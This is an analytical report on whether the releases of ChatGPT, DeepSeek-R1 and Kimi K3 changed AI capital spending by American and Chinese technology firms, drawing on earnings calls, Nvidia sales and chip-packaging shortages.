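Microsoft's extra spending in 2023 had an obvious commercial cause. OpenAI ran its models in Microsoft's data centers, so every new ChatGPT user meant more work for Microsoft's chips. Platformonomics estimates that about $9 billion of Microsoft's capex that year, or 22 percent, was for AI. Capex had stayed at 13 to 14 percent of revenue for years and then rose by about four percentage points. The estimate attributes that rise to AI and assumes that the old share would otherwise have continued. It probably understates Microsoft's AI effort, because the company also paid billions to rent chips from firms such as CoreWeave and Oracle, which does not count as capex.

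Microsoft's capital spending did not jump in the quarter of ChatGPT's release. It spent $6.8 billion from October to December 2022, slightly below its quarterly average for 2022. In January 2023 Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, forecast an increase for the next quarter, with "normal quarterly spend variability". On the April earnings call she forecast a "material" increase over the previous quarter, driven by investment in AI infrastructure. In June she and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, briefed investors on the growth in spending still to come. Microsoft spent an average of $10.3 billion a quarter in 2023.

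Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, partly because it feared Google's lead in AI. A month before the investment, Scott sent an email about OpenAI to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, the company's co-founder. He wrote that he had grown very worried about Google's lead in training AI models. Microsoft's engineers had needed about six months to train their own version of BERT, a language model that Google had described publicly in 2018, because their computing systems weren't good enough. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted the deal. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

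This is unusually good evidence of motive because Scott was writing privately, years before anyone needed to explain ChatGPT. He was arguing for a deal, though, so he had some reason to stress the threat. The deal also gave OpenAI new money rather than redirecting money it already had. Nadella told investors in January 2023 that Microsoft had spent three and a half to four years building supercomputers for training AI models, and that OpenAI used them to train its models. Google's lead therefore probably helped produce ChatGPT by prompting Microsoft to invest in OpenAI. Nobody knows whether OpenAI could have found another investor with as much computing power, so it is unclear whether Google's lead made ChatGPT arrive earlier. Scott described a gap that had built up over years, so Microsoft was not reacting to a single startling release.

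Microsoft announced a much larger investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. The Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022 that the two companies were already in advanced talks, so ChatGPT cannot be the reason the talks began, though it may have changed the size or terms of the investment. Microsoft was also already selling its cloud customers access to OpenAI's models. On its October 2022 earnings call, Microsoft (2022) said it had just added the image generator DALL-E to that service.

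### Nvidia's orders and the packaging shortage

Capital spending lags decisions to expand, because companies generally pay for chips around the time they receive them, which in 2023 could be most of a year after ordering. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, gave an earlier sign of demand in May 2023, when it forecast revenue of about $11 billion for the quarter ending in July. Analysts had expected about $7.2 billion. The difference of nearly $4 billion shows how far orders had exceeded analysts' expectations. It doesn't measure ChatGPT's whole effect, because analysts already knew about ChatGPT and about Nvidia's new H100 chip, which would have raised sales even without ChatGPT.

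Nvidia's data-center revenue was $4.3 billion in the quarter ending in April 2023, then $10.3 billion, $14.5 billion and $18.4 billion in the next three quarters. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity from suppliers also grew from about $7 billion at the end of April to about $11 billion at the end of July. The first big jump in sales came roughly six months after ChatGPT's release, which is about how long a large chip order normally takes. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Nvidia's AI-related sales grew more than fourfold during 2023, after which growth slowed to about 70 percent a year.

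These orders are the strongest evidence of expansion after ChatGPT, but it is less clear that rivalry caused them. Nvidia's data-center revenue for the year to January 2024 was about $32 billion higher than the year before, while the three big cloud companies' combined capex did not change. Some of the chips must have gone to other buyers, including the smaller firms that rented chips to Microsoft. The cloud companies probably also bought more AI chips and fewer ordinary servers. Many of the chip buyers weren't competing with OpenAI, but had seen that people wanted chatbots and that somebody would pay to run them. A company can expand because a competitor threatens its business or because a competitor has shown that a market exists, and we can't tell which from chip orders alone.

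Manufacturers could not keep up with the orders because they lacked capacity for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) packaging, the step that joins a processor to its high-speed memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC did most of this work. In September 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, said it was meeting only about 80 percent of customers' needs and that the shortage should ease in a year and a half, or around March 2025 (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC*). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected some relief sooner, towards the end of 2024, after the company had doubled its packaging capacity. Google and Amazon could not avoid the shortage by designing their own AI chips, because those chips needed the same packaging.

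Buyers of the H100 waited eight to eleven months at the worst of the shortage but only three or four by early 2024, according to a note by the bank UBS described in Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*. Waits shortened much sooner than Liu's forecast suggested. TSMC may have expanded faster than planned, and American export restrictions may have freed chips that Nvidia would otherwise have sold in China. UBS thought shorter waits might mean Nvidia's growth was close to its peak, but the 70 percent annual growth that Epoch AI reports suggests that supply had improved without demand falling.

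During the shortage, extra orders could increase the global supply of AI chips only if they led TSMC and its suppliers to build more capacity. The orders did lead to more capacity, but it arrived in 2024. Any speedup in AI development from a larger chip supply would therefore have begun a year or more after ChatGPT's release.

### Why rivals' spending stayed flat

Rivals' capex might have stayed flat because ChatGPT did not lead them to spend more on AI, because the orders they placed in response did not arrive until 2024, or because they offset higher AI spending with cuts elsewhere. The companies' accounts allow a partial test of each explanation.

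Total capital spending by the three cloud companies was flat in 2023 because Amazon cut spending on warehouses and other non-cloud operations. Without that non-cloud spending, the total rose from about $87 billion in 2022 to $98 billion in 2023, or 12 percent. Microsoft accounted for more than all of that increase. Spending by OpenAI's rivals fell, by about $2 billion at Google and AWS combined and by nearly $4 billion at Meta.

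Cuts elsewhere could also have hidden a shift toward AI within each company. Google was reducing its office space in 2023 and recorded $1.8 billion in charges for leaving buildings. In January of that year it extended the assumed working life of its servers from four years to six, which suggests it meant to replace them less often. Google could have spent the money saved on offices and ordinary servers on AI chips. That would be a large reallocation, but outsiders couldn't see it in total capital spending because Google doesn't publish separate figures for AI. Its research and development expenses rose by 15 percent, or about 11 percent without the costs of layoffs and office closures, while its revenue grew by 9 percent. Much of that money pays salaries, so the increase is weak evidence about chip purchases.

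The evidence for a delayed response is strongest at Google. Alphabet's capital spending in the first nine months of 2023 was $21.2 billion, 11 percent less than in the same months of 2022. In the fourth quarter it was $11.0 billion, 45 percent more than a year earlier. An order placed on 21 December 2022, when Google's "code red" became public, would have arrived between late August and late November 2023 if delivery took eight to eleven months. The fourth-quarter jump fits that timing well, but it also fits an order placed in the spring with a shorter wait. However, Platformonomics had been expecting Google to replace a large part of its servers since 2022, based on its previous four-year cycle. An overdue replacement would have raised spending in much the same way, and one quarter of data isn't enough to distinguish it from a response to ChatGPT.

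Late deliveries could move spending from one year to the next. Microsoft reported lower capex than it had expected in the last quarter of 2023 because a supplier's delivery of computing capacity slipped into 2024. It had also begun to list the supply of AI chips among the risks in its annual report. It still raised its capex by 45 percent, so the shortage did not prevent every large buyer from expanding in 2023. Expansion depended on a buyer's place in the queue for chips, and Amazon's seems to have been poor. Platformonomics describes a dispute in which Amazon resisted hosting Nvidia's own cloud service for months, then gave way in order to get more chips. This account is partly an outsider's inference, but it would help explain why Amazon received fewer H100s than its share of the cloud market would suggest.

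Late deliveries explain the rest of Amazon's behaviour less well. AWS had built more capacity than it needed, and its revenue growth had slowed to 12 or 13 percent, which is reason enough to cut spending. When Amazon reported its 2023 results, it said that capex would rise in 2024, largely for generative AI, but that it was still working through its plans and would not give a number. If Amazon had placed very large orders a year earlier and was simply waiting for them, it should have had a firmer idea of what it would spend.

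Meta's spending shows no sign of a delayed response within 2023. Its capex in the last quarter was $7.9 billion, 14 percent less than a year before. Equipment it had received but not yet paid for grew by only $0.8 billion over the year, too little to account for the fall of nearly $4 billion in annual capex. Meta's earlier forecast is stronger evidence. In November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, the company forecast capex of $34 billion to $37 billion for 2023. It spent about $6 billion less than the low end of that range. ChatGPT could have raised Meta's spending only if the company would otherwise have cut even more.

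A company can build less without losing interest in AI. At the end of 2022, Meta abandoned data-center assets worth $1.3 billion and moved to a new design, which would delay construction whatever the reason. It expected to speed up work on the new sites in 2024. But its restructuring had begun in 2022, so the pause at least partly predates ChatGPT.

The large internet companies' capex grew faster as 2024 went on, which suggests that the increase did not consist mainly of orders from early 2023 finally arriving. If it had, growth should have been largest at the start of the year and then faded. According to *Webscale Market Review, 4Q24*, these companies' capex was 26 percent higher than a year earlier in the first quarter of 2024, then 53, 61 and 78 percent higher in the following three. Meta's plans kept growing too. In February 2024 it forecast capex of $30 billion to $37 billion for the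 year, having just raised the top of the range by $2 billion. The middle of that range was only about 5 percent above what it had spent in 2022. Meta ended up spending $39.2 billion in 2024.

Much of the 2024 spending must therefore have come from decisions that companies made well after their initial reaction to ChatGPT. By then they had also seen GPT-4, a year of demand from paying customers and each other's budgets. ChatGPT may have started all of this, but later decisions had more causes besides ChatGPT. A delayed response could plausibly explain Google's spending in the last quarter of 2023 and some of the early growth in 2024, but not why AWS and Meta cut their spending or why growth kept getting faster.

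### AI talk and investment in the wider economy

*AI Hype or Reality?* (Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compared what American companies in general said about AI with how much they invested. It used transcripts of earnings calls, the quarterly calls on which executives discuss results with analysts. Earlier work by the same team had found more than five times as many sentences mentioning AI after ChatGPT's release as before. The new study compared each company's talk about AI with the investment reported in its 10-K, the annual report that listed American companies must file with the financial regulator.

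*AI Hype or Reality?* found no increase in capital spending or research and development similar to the rise in companies' talk about AI. Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Optimism and Uncertainty*, classed more than 30 percent of the sentences about AI as optimistic, 10 percent as pessimistic and the rest as neutral. Companies also expressed more uncertainty about AI than before.

Kalyani and Li (2026) examined the same question up to the autumn of 2025 in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, which shares an author with the first study. They scored each call by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive words in the sentences about AI, then dividing by the total number of sentences. They classed a company as AI-positive in any quarter when its score was well above the long-run average. In 2023 capital spending grew more slowly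 at AI-positive companies than at others. After that it grew faster, and by the first three quarters of 2025 the gap was about 25 percentage points. AI-positive companies have accounted for all the growth in listed companies' investment since early 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that the St. Louis researchers now also find the link between favourable talk and investment that was missing in 2024.

The timing matches the hyperscalers' accounts but hardly confirms them independently, because the same companies largely produce the economy-wide pattern. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which as a group cut or held back spending in 2023 and then spent heavily, supplied most of the investment growth among AI-positive companies. Most companies in that group did not increase their investment much. The method also can't show whether the positive talk about AI or the investment came first, since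 a company that has just spent billions on data centers will naturally speak well of AI.

Smaller companies that talked about AI may also have been using it, even if their capital spending didn't rise. A retailer or a bank that starts using a chatbot usually pays a subscription or a cloud bill, which is an operating cost, not capital spending. The spending on chips appears in Microsoft's or Amazon's accounts instead. Kalyani and Li think that demand from these smaller customers gave the largest companies a reason to build. If they are right, some of the spending in 2024 was a response to customers' orders rather than to a rival's success.

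Executives' mentions of AI also rose before capital spending did. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* tracks how often executives mention AI when they discuss productivity. They almost never did before ChatGPT. The share of these discussions that mentioned AI rose quickly in 2023, when the largest companies' combined capital spending was flat, and levelled off in 2024, when that spending grew by more than half.

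## American spending plans after DeepSeek-R1, 2025

DeepSeek-R1 came out in the middle of a boom in capital spending, whereas ChatGPT came out just before a year in which most large technology companies held theirs flat. By 6 February 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned to spend a total of about $320 billion that year, up from $246 billion in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). The companies published most of these figures within three weeks of R1's release on 20 January, but American companies usually present their annual results and spending plans in late January and early February, so the timing alone doesn't show that they were responding to R1.

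### Five weeks of announcements

| Date, 2025 | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Microsoft puts its AI data-center spending at about $80 billion for the fiscal year to June 2025 | Before R1 |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | Release |
| 21 January | OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, $500 billion over four years | Between release and market fall |
| 24 January | Meta plans capex of $60–65 billion for 2025 | Between release and market fall |
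| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17 percent | Market fall |
| 4 February | Alphabet plans capex of about $75 billion for 2025 | After market fall |
| 6 February | Amazon indicates capex of more than $100 billion for 2025 | After market fall |

Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion cannot be a response to R1, because the company described it in *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), 17 days before R1 came out. Microsoft said it was "on track" to spend that amount in a fiscal year that was already half over. It had invested $20 billion from July to September 2024, CFO Dive reports, so the annual figure roughly continued that quarter's rate. In the same post, Microsoft urged the United States to win a race with China, so it was already using Chinese competition as an argument before R1. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, repeated the $80 billion figure at Davos in late January,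 which can make the earlier plan look like a response to R1.

OpenAI announced Stargate one day after DeepSeek (2025) announced R1. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the venture would start spending $100 billion immediately. Its partners included SoftBank, Oracle and an Emirati investment fund, and a deal among them could not have been arranged in a day. Data Phoenix's *Stargate, the data center project deserving of a White House event* reports that the developer Crusoe was already building the first site, in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle. OpenAI chose to make the announcement on the second day of the Trump administration for the publicity, according to S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025).

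Among the four big spenders, only Meta announced its figure between R1's release and the market fall. The date comes from press coverage by SiliconANGLE (2025), which on 29 January placed the plan in the previous week. In the four days between R1's release and the announcement, Meta's chief executive could have raised the figure but not planned the buildings it would pay for. It is unclear how much the figure surprised analysts. To Vima (2025), reprinting a Wall Street Journal article, put it roughly 70 percent above their projections. That would mean they had expected about $37 billion, less than the $39.2 billion Meta spent in 2024, so the 70 percent is more likely a comparison with the previous year.

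Amazon's executives said on 6 February that spending would continue at about the rate of the last quarter of 2024, which was $26 billion including leased equipment, according to To Vima. They gave no full-year figure, but four such quarters make $104 billion. Amazon had reached that rate before R1 came out.

### DeepSeek-V3 as the starting point

R1 may be the wrong starting point for measuring competitors' responses, since they could already have reacted to V3, the model underneath it. Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets* that DeepSeek's technical report on V3, dated 27 December 2024, put its training cost at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Estimates for GPT-4 are around $79 million. The V3 figure that alarmed investors in late January had therefore been public for a month. R1 added step-by-step reasoning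 at $2.19 per million output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with the $60 OpenAI charged for o1-preview.

If the count starts from the release of DeepSeek-V3 instead of R1, only Microsoft's announcement moves from before the event to after it, and Microsoft had already spent much of the money by then. The earlier date matters more for Meta and Alphabet because it gives them four or five weeks to react, instead of four days for Meta and two weeks for Alphabet. It also makes statements from October 2024 a safer baseline than forecasts from January 2025.

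The best date also depends on who is reacting. AI researchers could study V3 in December, but investors did not react until late January, after seeing how many people were using R1 and what outside experts thought of it.

### How much of Alphabet's budget could be due to DeepSeek

Alphabet spent $52.5 billion on capital expenditures in 2024 and planned to spend about $75 billion in 2025, an increase of 43 percent. The plan was $17 billion, or 29 percent, above the roughly $58 billion analysts had expected, according to RTÉ's *Alphabet plans massive capex hike, reports cloud revenue growth slowed* (2025). Newsio's *Alphabet expects to invest about $75 billion in capital expenditures in 2025* (2025) gives a consensus figure of $59.7 billion, which makes the difference about $15 billion. If analysts were right about what Alphabet would have spent anyway, DeepSeek accounts for at most $15–17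 billion of the plan.

The analysts' forecasts were probably too low. Alphabet spent $14 billion in the last quarter of 2024, or $56 billion at an annual rate, so the consensus implied almost no further growth. Yet on Alphabet's *2024 Q3 Earnings Call* (2024), two months before V3, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi had said that capex would rise in 2025, though "likely not the same percent step-up" as between 2023 and 2024. That earlier increase turned out to be 63 percent. A rise of either 15 or 43 percent would fit her description, so her remark doesn't establish what Alphabet planned in October, but it makes a large increase less surprising than the consensus suggests. The consensus also dates from two weeks after R1, so some analysts may have already cut their forecasts after the market fall, and others may have raised theirs after Meta's announcement.

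Lead times narrow the estimate further. Alphabet expected to spend $16–18 billion in the first quarter of 2025, compared with the $14.3 billion analysts expected, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Given the waits for chips and buildings, Alphabet must have committed most of that money before either DeepSeek model came out. Four quarters at $17 billion, the middle of the range, total $68 billion. That leaves about $7 billion of the year's $75 billion for later decisions that DeepSeek could have influenced, or between $3 billion and $11 billion using the ends of the range. Ordinary growth later in the year could account for all of that remainder.

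On Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call* (2025), Ashkenazi presented the $75 billion as the increase she had mentioned in October. She said the cloud business had ended 2024 with more demand than it had capacity to serve. At an investor conference on 4 March, she explained that divisions such as Google DeepMind, Cloud, Search and YouTube state their needs and the company adds them up over the long term (transcript in Alphabet, 2025). She said about half of the AI computing power in 2025 would go to the cloud business. She did not mention DeepSeek, and she stressed that new capacity takes time, saying "it's not a light switch". Adding up divisions' needs this way would be unlikely to produce a new total within two weeks, though senior managers can always change the result.

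Ashkenazi had good reason to talk about customers. Alphabet's shares fell 9 percent in after-hours trading on 4 February, and its cloud revenue growth had slowed to 30 percent from 35 percent a quarter earlier. Either a shortage of capacity or weak demand could explain the slowdown. She told the March conference that she had personally checked the list of waiting customers, which outsiders could not do. Later results support her. A year afterwards, in *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai reported that cloud growth had sped up significantly, as one would expect if a lack of capacity had been holding it back.

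### Cheaper AI could mean less spending or more

The $7 billion is an upper limit only if DeepSeek pushed spending up, and in early 2025 people disagreed about whether it would raise or lower spending. R1 suggested that a company could train a strong model with far fewer chips, a reason to spend less. It also showed that a little-known Chinese company could nearly catch up with OpenAI, a reason for companies afraid of losing their lead to spend more. If the first reason mattered more at Alphabet, the company might have announced more than $75 billion without R1.

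R1 also made AI cheaper to use, which could either reduce or increase total demand for computing power. If each chatbot answer needs a tenth of the computing power it did before, total demand halves when people ask for five times as many answers and doubles when they ask for twenty times as many. Economists call such an increase the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century argument that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

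Executives mostly predicted higher demand. To Vima quotes Nadella as saying, "As AI becomes more efficient and accessible, we will see exponentially more demand." Sundar Pichai called DeepSeek "a tremendous team" on Alphabet's February call and argued that falling costs would make more uses of AI feasible. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more guarded on 29 January. According to Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business*, he still expected heavy spending on infrastructure to be an advantage but thought it "way too early to call that". He also said the recent news had strengthened Meta's conviction that the standard AI system should be American. All three men had just committed their companies to large budgets, so they had an interest in arguing that cheap AI would fill the new data centers.

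The rise in spending is weak evidence that fear of DeepSeek caused it, because people could also have used DeepSeek to explain a cut. How companies used the money may help show their motives. A company worried about its lead would put extra computing power into research and training, whereas one expecting more use would put it into running models for customers. Alphabet's plan to give half of its AI computing power to its cloud business fits an expectation of more use better than worry about its lead. Pichai also said that the share of spending on running models, compared with training, had grown for three years. However, the division is imperfect because some cloud customers rent chips to train their own models.

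### Investors' reaction to R1 and Kimi K3

Investors expected R1 to reduce spending. On 27 January Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, its largest one-day loss, and an index of chip makers' shares fell 9.1 percent. Shares in Meta, which buys chips, rose 1.9 percent. If investors had expected R1 to set off a spending race, Nvidia should have gained. Investors also disliked the higher budgets. Microsoft and Alphabet each lost about $200 billion in value after reporting slower cloud growth and higher spending, according to The Irish Times. Executives who wanted to please shareholders that month would have announced smaller budgets.

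Taboga compares the fall in share prices in January 2025 with the one that followed Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. The S&P 500 lost 1.5 percent both times, and the Nasdaq 100 lost 3.0 percent after R1 and 3.1 percent after K3. But Nvidia fell only 4.6 percent after K3, while two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35 and 17 percent. Taboga attributes the difference to price. Running a standard set of tests cost only 29 percent less with K3 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so investors had little reason to expect lower demand for chips, though they did have reason to worry about other companies that sell similar models.

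Taboga warns that these returns do not estimate the effect of either release. Both event windows fell in earnings season, and K3's also coincided with a wider fall in chip stocks and an escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Other news could have added to a release's effect or offset it, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than the measured fall. Taboga chose 24–27 January as the window for R1 because market commentators had identified those days as the time when prices moved, so it was bound to contain a large movement. From close to close, the R1 window covers one trading day, while K3's covers two.

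Taboga's evidence on what happened afterwards is more useful. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so demand for computing power did not fall. Use of AI grew even faster on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes programmers' requests to many models. Its weekly traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 to 23 percent, but their traffic still grew nearly fortyfold.

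Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures rule out the collapse in demand that some investors feared. They don't establish that cheap models caused the growth, because AI also became much more capable in those eighteen months. Some of the increase on OpenRouter may just reflect the marketplace's popularity. The figures also don't show how many chips companies would have bought if R1 had never come out.

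### Larger budgets in 2025 and 2026

The February 2025 budgets soon looked small. By October Amazon expected to spend $125 billion that year, and Alphabet was spending $24 billion a quarter, according to Platformonomics, when its February plan had implied an average of less than $19 billion. The budgets for 2026 were larger again:

| Company | For 2025, as of February 2025, $ billion | For 2026, as of January 2026, $ billion | For 2026, as of October 2026, $ billion |
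|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Over 100 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 75 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 60–65 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 80 (year to June 2025) | Over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Four companies together | About 320 | Over 640 | 720–740 |

The 2026 figures come from Platformonomics, which also reports that the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024. They spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Platformonomics says they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

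Executives mostly attributed the spending to customer demand. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, cited "significant signals of demand" in February 2025. In October 2026 he said Amazon's cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in each of the next two years. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong cloud growth at Alphabet and Microsoft as well. Microsoft had just lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers.

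Rivals feature most clearly in coverage of Meta. *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026) describes the company as racing to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic when it announced its 2026 budget of up to $135 billion. The description is the reporter's, and the rivals it names are all American. It is still plausible, because in early 2025 Meta planned to increase its spending by more than half even though it had no cloud customers waiting for capacity.

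Customer demand and rivalry are hard to fully separate. A cloud company that can't serve a customer may lose that customer to a competitor, so building for demand is also a way of competing. Executives have also had more reason to point to paying customers as the spending has become harder to afford. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capex, was $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down 70 percent from a year earlier. Still, a steady shortage of cloud capacity explains two years of rising budgets better than the release of one model in January 2025 does.

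Kimi K3 provides a rough check on whether a startling Chinese release raises American budgets. The companies' combined spending forecast for 2026 barely changed in the three months after K3, going from $720–745 billion in the July results to $720–740 billion in the October results. However, the July figures may already have included some reaction, and most chips ordered in response would arrive only in 2027. The companies do expect to spend more in 2027, but they were already raising their budgets every year before K3.

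### Comparison with the trend since GPT-4

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* covers the same four companies and Oracle. To make the companies comparable, Epoch adds up the cash spending and new finance leases in their financial filings. On this measure, their combined capex has grown about 70 percent a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, reaching nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. At that rate, it would reach $770 billion in 2026. The four companies other than Oracle plan to spend $720–740 billion, which would be consistent with that total if Oracle spent $30–50 billion, allowing for some differences in definition.

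The budgets that companies announced in the weeks around R1's release were well below this trend. Spending $320 billion in 2025 would have been 30 percent more than in 2024, about half the previous year's growth rate. The companies may have privately planned more than they forecast. But spending kept up with the trend only because they raised their budgets again later in 2025, when they had months of new orders and several more rival models to consider.

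Epoch AI describes spending growth over the whole period since GPT-4 with one rate, and spending has stayed close to that rate. In February 2026, Epoch projected spending of $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the actual figure at $156.1 billion. The projection was a fairly easy test because the quarter was already under way, but there is no sign that the trend changed after R1.

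A steady trend doesn't prove that R1 had no effect. To grow 70 percent a year, spending has to rise by more each year, by about $200 billion in 2025 and nearly $300 billion in 2026. Analysts and the companies expected growth in 2026 to fall below the trend, so spending might have slowed without pressure from rivals. The trend also starts in 2023, when spending was flat, and starting from a low point makes later growth look faster.

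DeepSeek might have influenced $7 billion of Alphabet's budget, equal to about a tenth of the $68 billion that Alphabet would have spent at its first-quarter rate. If DeepSeek had raised every company's budget by a tenth, and spending was growing 70 percent a year, the companies would have reached each level of spending a little over two months early.

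## Chinese companies after DeepSeek-R1, 2025

DeepSeek's rivals in China had at least as much to fear from R1 as American companies did. They were competing with DeepSeek for users and engineers, and DeepSeek was giving away a model as good as the ones they hoped to sell. Unlike American companies, they also had a separate reason to spend quickly, because the US government was considering a ban on the best Nvidia chip they could still buy.

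### Hurried releases and changes of strategy

Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Max model on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1 and on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most people in China are off work. Dawn's *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3* (2025) treats the odd date as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek. Training such a model takes far longer than nine days, or even the month that had passed since V3, so DeepSeek could have changed only the launch date. If Alibaba would otherwise have waited until the public holiday ended on 4 February, it released the model about a week early.

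ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, updated its Doubao model two days after R1's release and claimed that it beat OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics test. The update may not have been a response to R1, since two days is hardly enough time to prepare a launch and ByteDance compared its model with OpenAI's. Dawn nevertheless presents it as part of a scramble among DeepSeek's domestic competitors.

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, changed its strategy more sharply. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. In mid-February 2025, Baidu said it would make its chatbot free in April and release its next model, Ernie 4.5, with open weights at the end of June. This was the clearest product response in China because Baidu abandoned a public position within four weeks of R1's release. The change made Baidu's models cheaper and easier to get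 but did not make them more capable.

At least one smaller laboratory, 01.AI, stopped competing at the frontier. The company, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, gave up training the largest models in early January, before R1 came out, and later sold business software built on DeepSeek's models. R1 could therefore have influenced only what the company did after it stopped.

### Three budgets

| Company | Plan | When it became public | Earlier figure for comparison |
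|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Over 150 billion yuan ($20.6 billion) of capex in 2025 | 23 January 2025 | Up to $7 billion for Nvidia chips outside China, reported in December 2024 |
| Alibaba | At least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years | 24 February 2025 | 200 billion yuan over three years, pledged in April 2020 |
| Tencent | Capex in the "low teens" as a percentage of 2025 revenue | 19 March 2025 | 12 percent of revenue in 2024 |

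ByteDance's budget almost certainly predates R1. Reuters' *ByteDance plans US$20bil capex in 2025, mostly on AI, sources say* (2025) came out three days after the model, too soon for a company to have drawn up a budget of that size in response. The Financial Times had already reported a narrower figure of $12 billion for AI infrastructure. According to Bernama (2025), this included about $6.8 billion to be spent abroad on improving ByteDance's own models, close to the $7 billion reported in December. It also included $5.5 billion for chips in China, double the 2024 amount, so ByteDance was already planning this increase when R1 appeared.

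Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, had also begun spending more before DeepSeek-R1's release. Its capital expenditure rose from $3.4 billion in 2023 to $10.7 billion in 2024, according to RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates* (2025). In March 2025, it forecast a much smaller further increase.

Alibaba's plan is the expansion most likely to have been caused by R1. It came five weeks after the release and, according to Alibaba (2025), exceeded the company's total spending on AI and cloud computing over the previous decade. The plan averages about 127 billion yuan a year, compared with 67 billion for the 2020 pledge, which Huang (2020) described as a major effort. But a five-year-old pledge is a poor estimate of what Alibaba would have spent in 2025 without R1.

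Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that "the explosion of AI has far exceeded expectations", according to EqualOcean's *Alibaba Announces CNY 380 Bn Investment in Cloud and AI*. Executives at Alphabet had presented their increase as planned all along, whereas Wu acknowledged a surprise, though he did not say that it was DeepSeek. Alibaba also had a political reason to announce a large investment that month. Its co-founder, Jack Ma, had been seen meeting President Xi Jinping a week earlier, after a government crackdown had held the industry back for years (Fortune, 2025). A company that had just regained official favour might well pledge more, and do so more publicly, whatever its competitors had released.

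### Chip orders before an expected ban

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. On 25 February 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models* cited six unnamed people who attributed a surge in H20 orders to DeepSeek. Two of them said that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had "significantly increased" their orders since January, but none of the six said by how much orders had risen. A source at a large server maker said that healthcare and education companies were buying H20 servers loaded with DeepSeek's models, whereas previously only rich banks and telecoms companies had bought AI servers.

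Stockpiling could also explain these orders. The US government was already considering limits on the H20, and Reuters said this "could be a factor". On 2 April The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year, "ahead of a potential U.S. ban". Reuters's sources also had some reason to attribute the orders to DeepSeek, since talk of stockpiling might have hastened the ban.

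The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The results that Nvidia (2025) published in May make it possible to check the size of the orders:

- $4.6 billion of H20s sold between 27 January and the new rule
- $2.5 billion that it could not ship in the rest of that quarter
- about $8.0 billion of lost sales in the following quarter

These add up to $15.1 billion, close to The Information's $16 billion, but the comparison is rough. Some of the chips sold in February must have been ordered before R1, and the $8 billion is an estimate by Nvidia, which opposed the export controls and had an interest in showing that they were expensive.

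Even so, the total is far above the previous year's rate. Analysts estimate that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024 for $12 billion, or $3 billion a quarter. Two quarters at that rate would come to $6 billion, so the other $9 billion or so would have to come from R1, stockpiling and ordinary growth. Ordinary growth could account for much of it. If every buyer had planned to double its purchases, as ByteDance planned to double its chip spending in China, two quarters would have come to $12 billion, leaving only about $3 billion. That growth assumption is on the high side, because ByteDance planned to place about 60 percent of those orders with Chinese chip makers.

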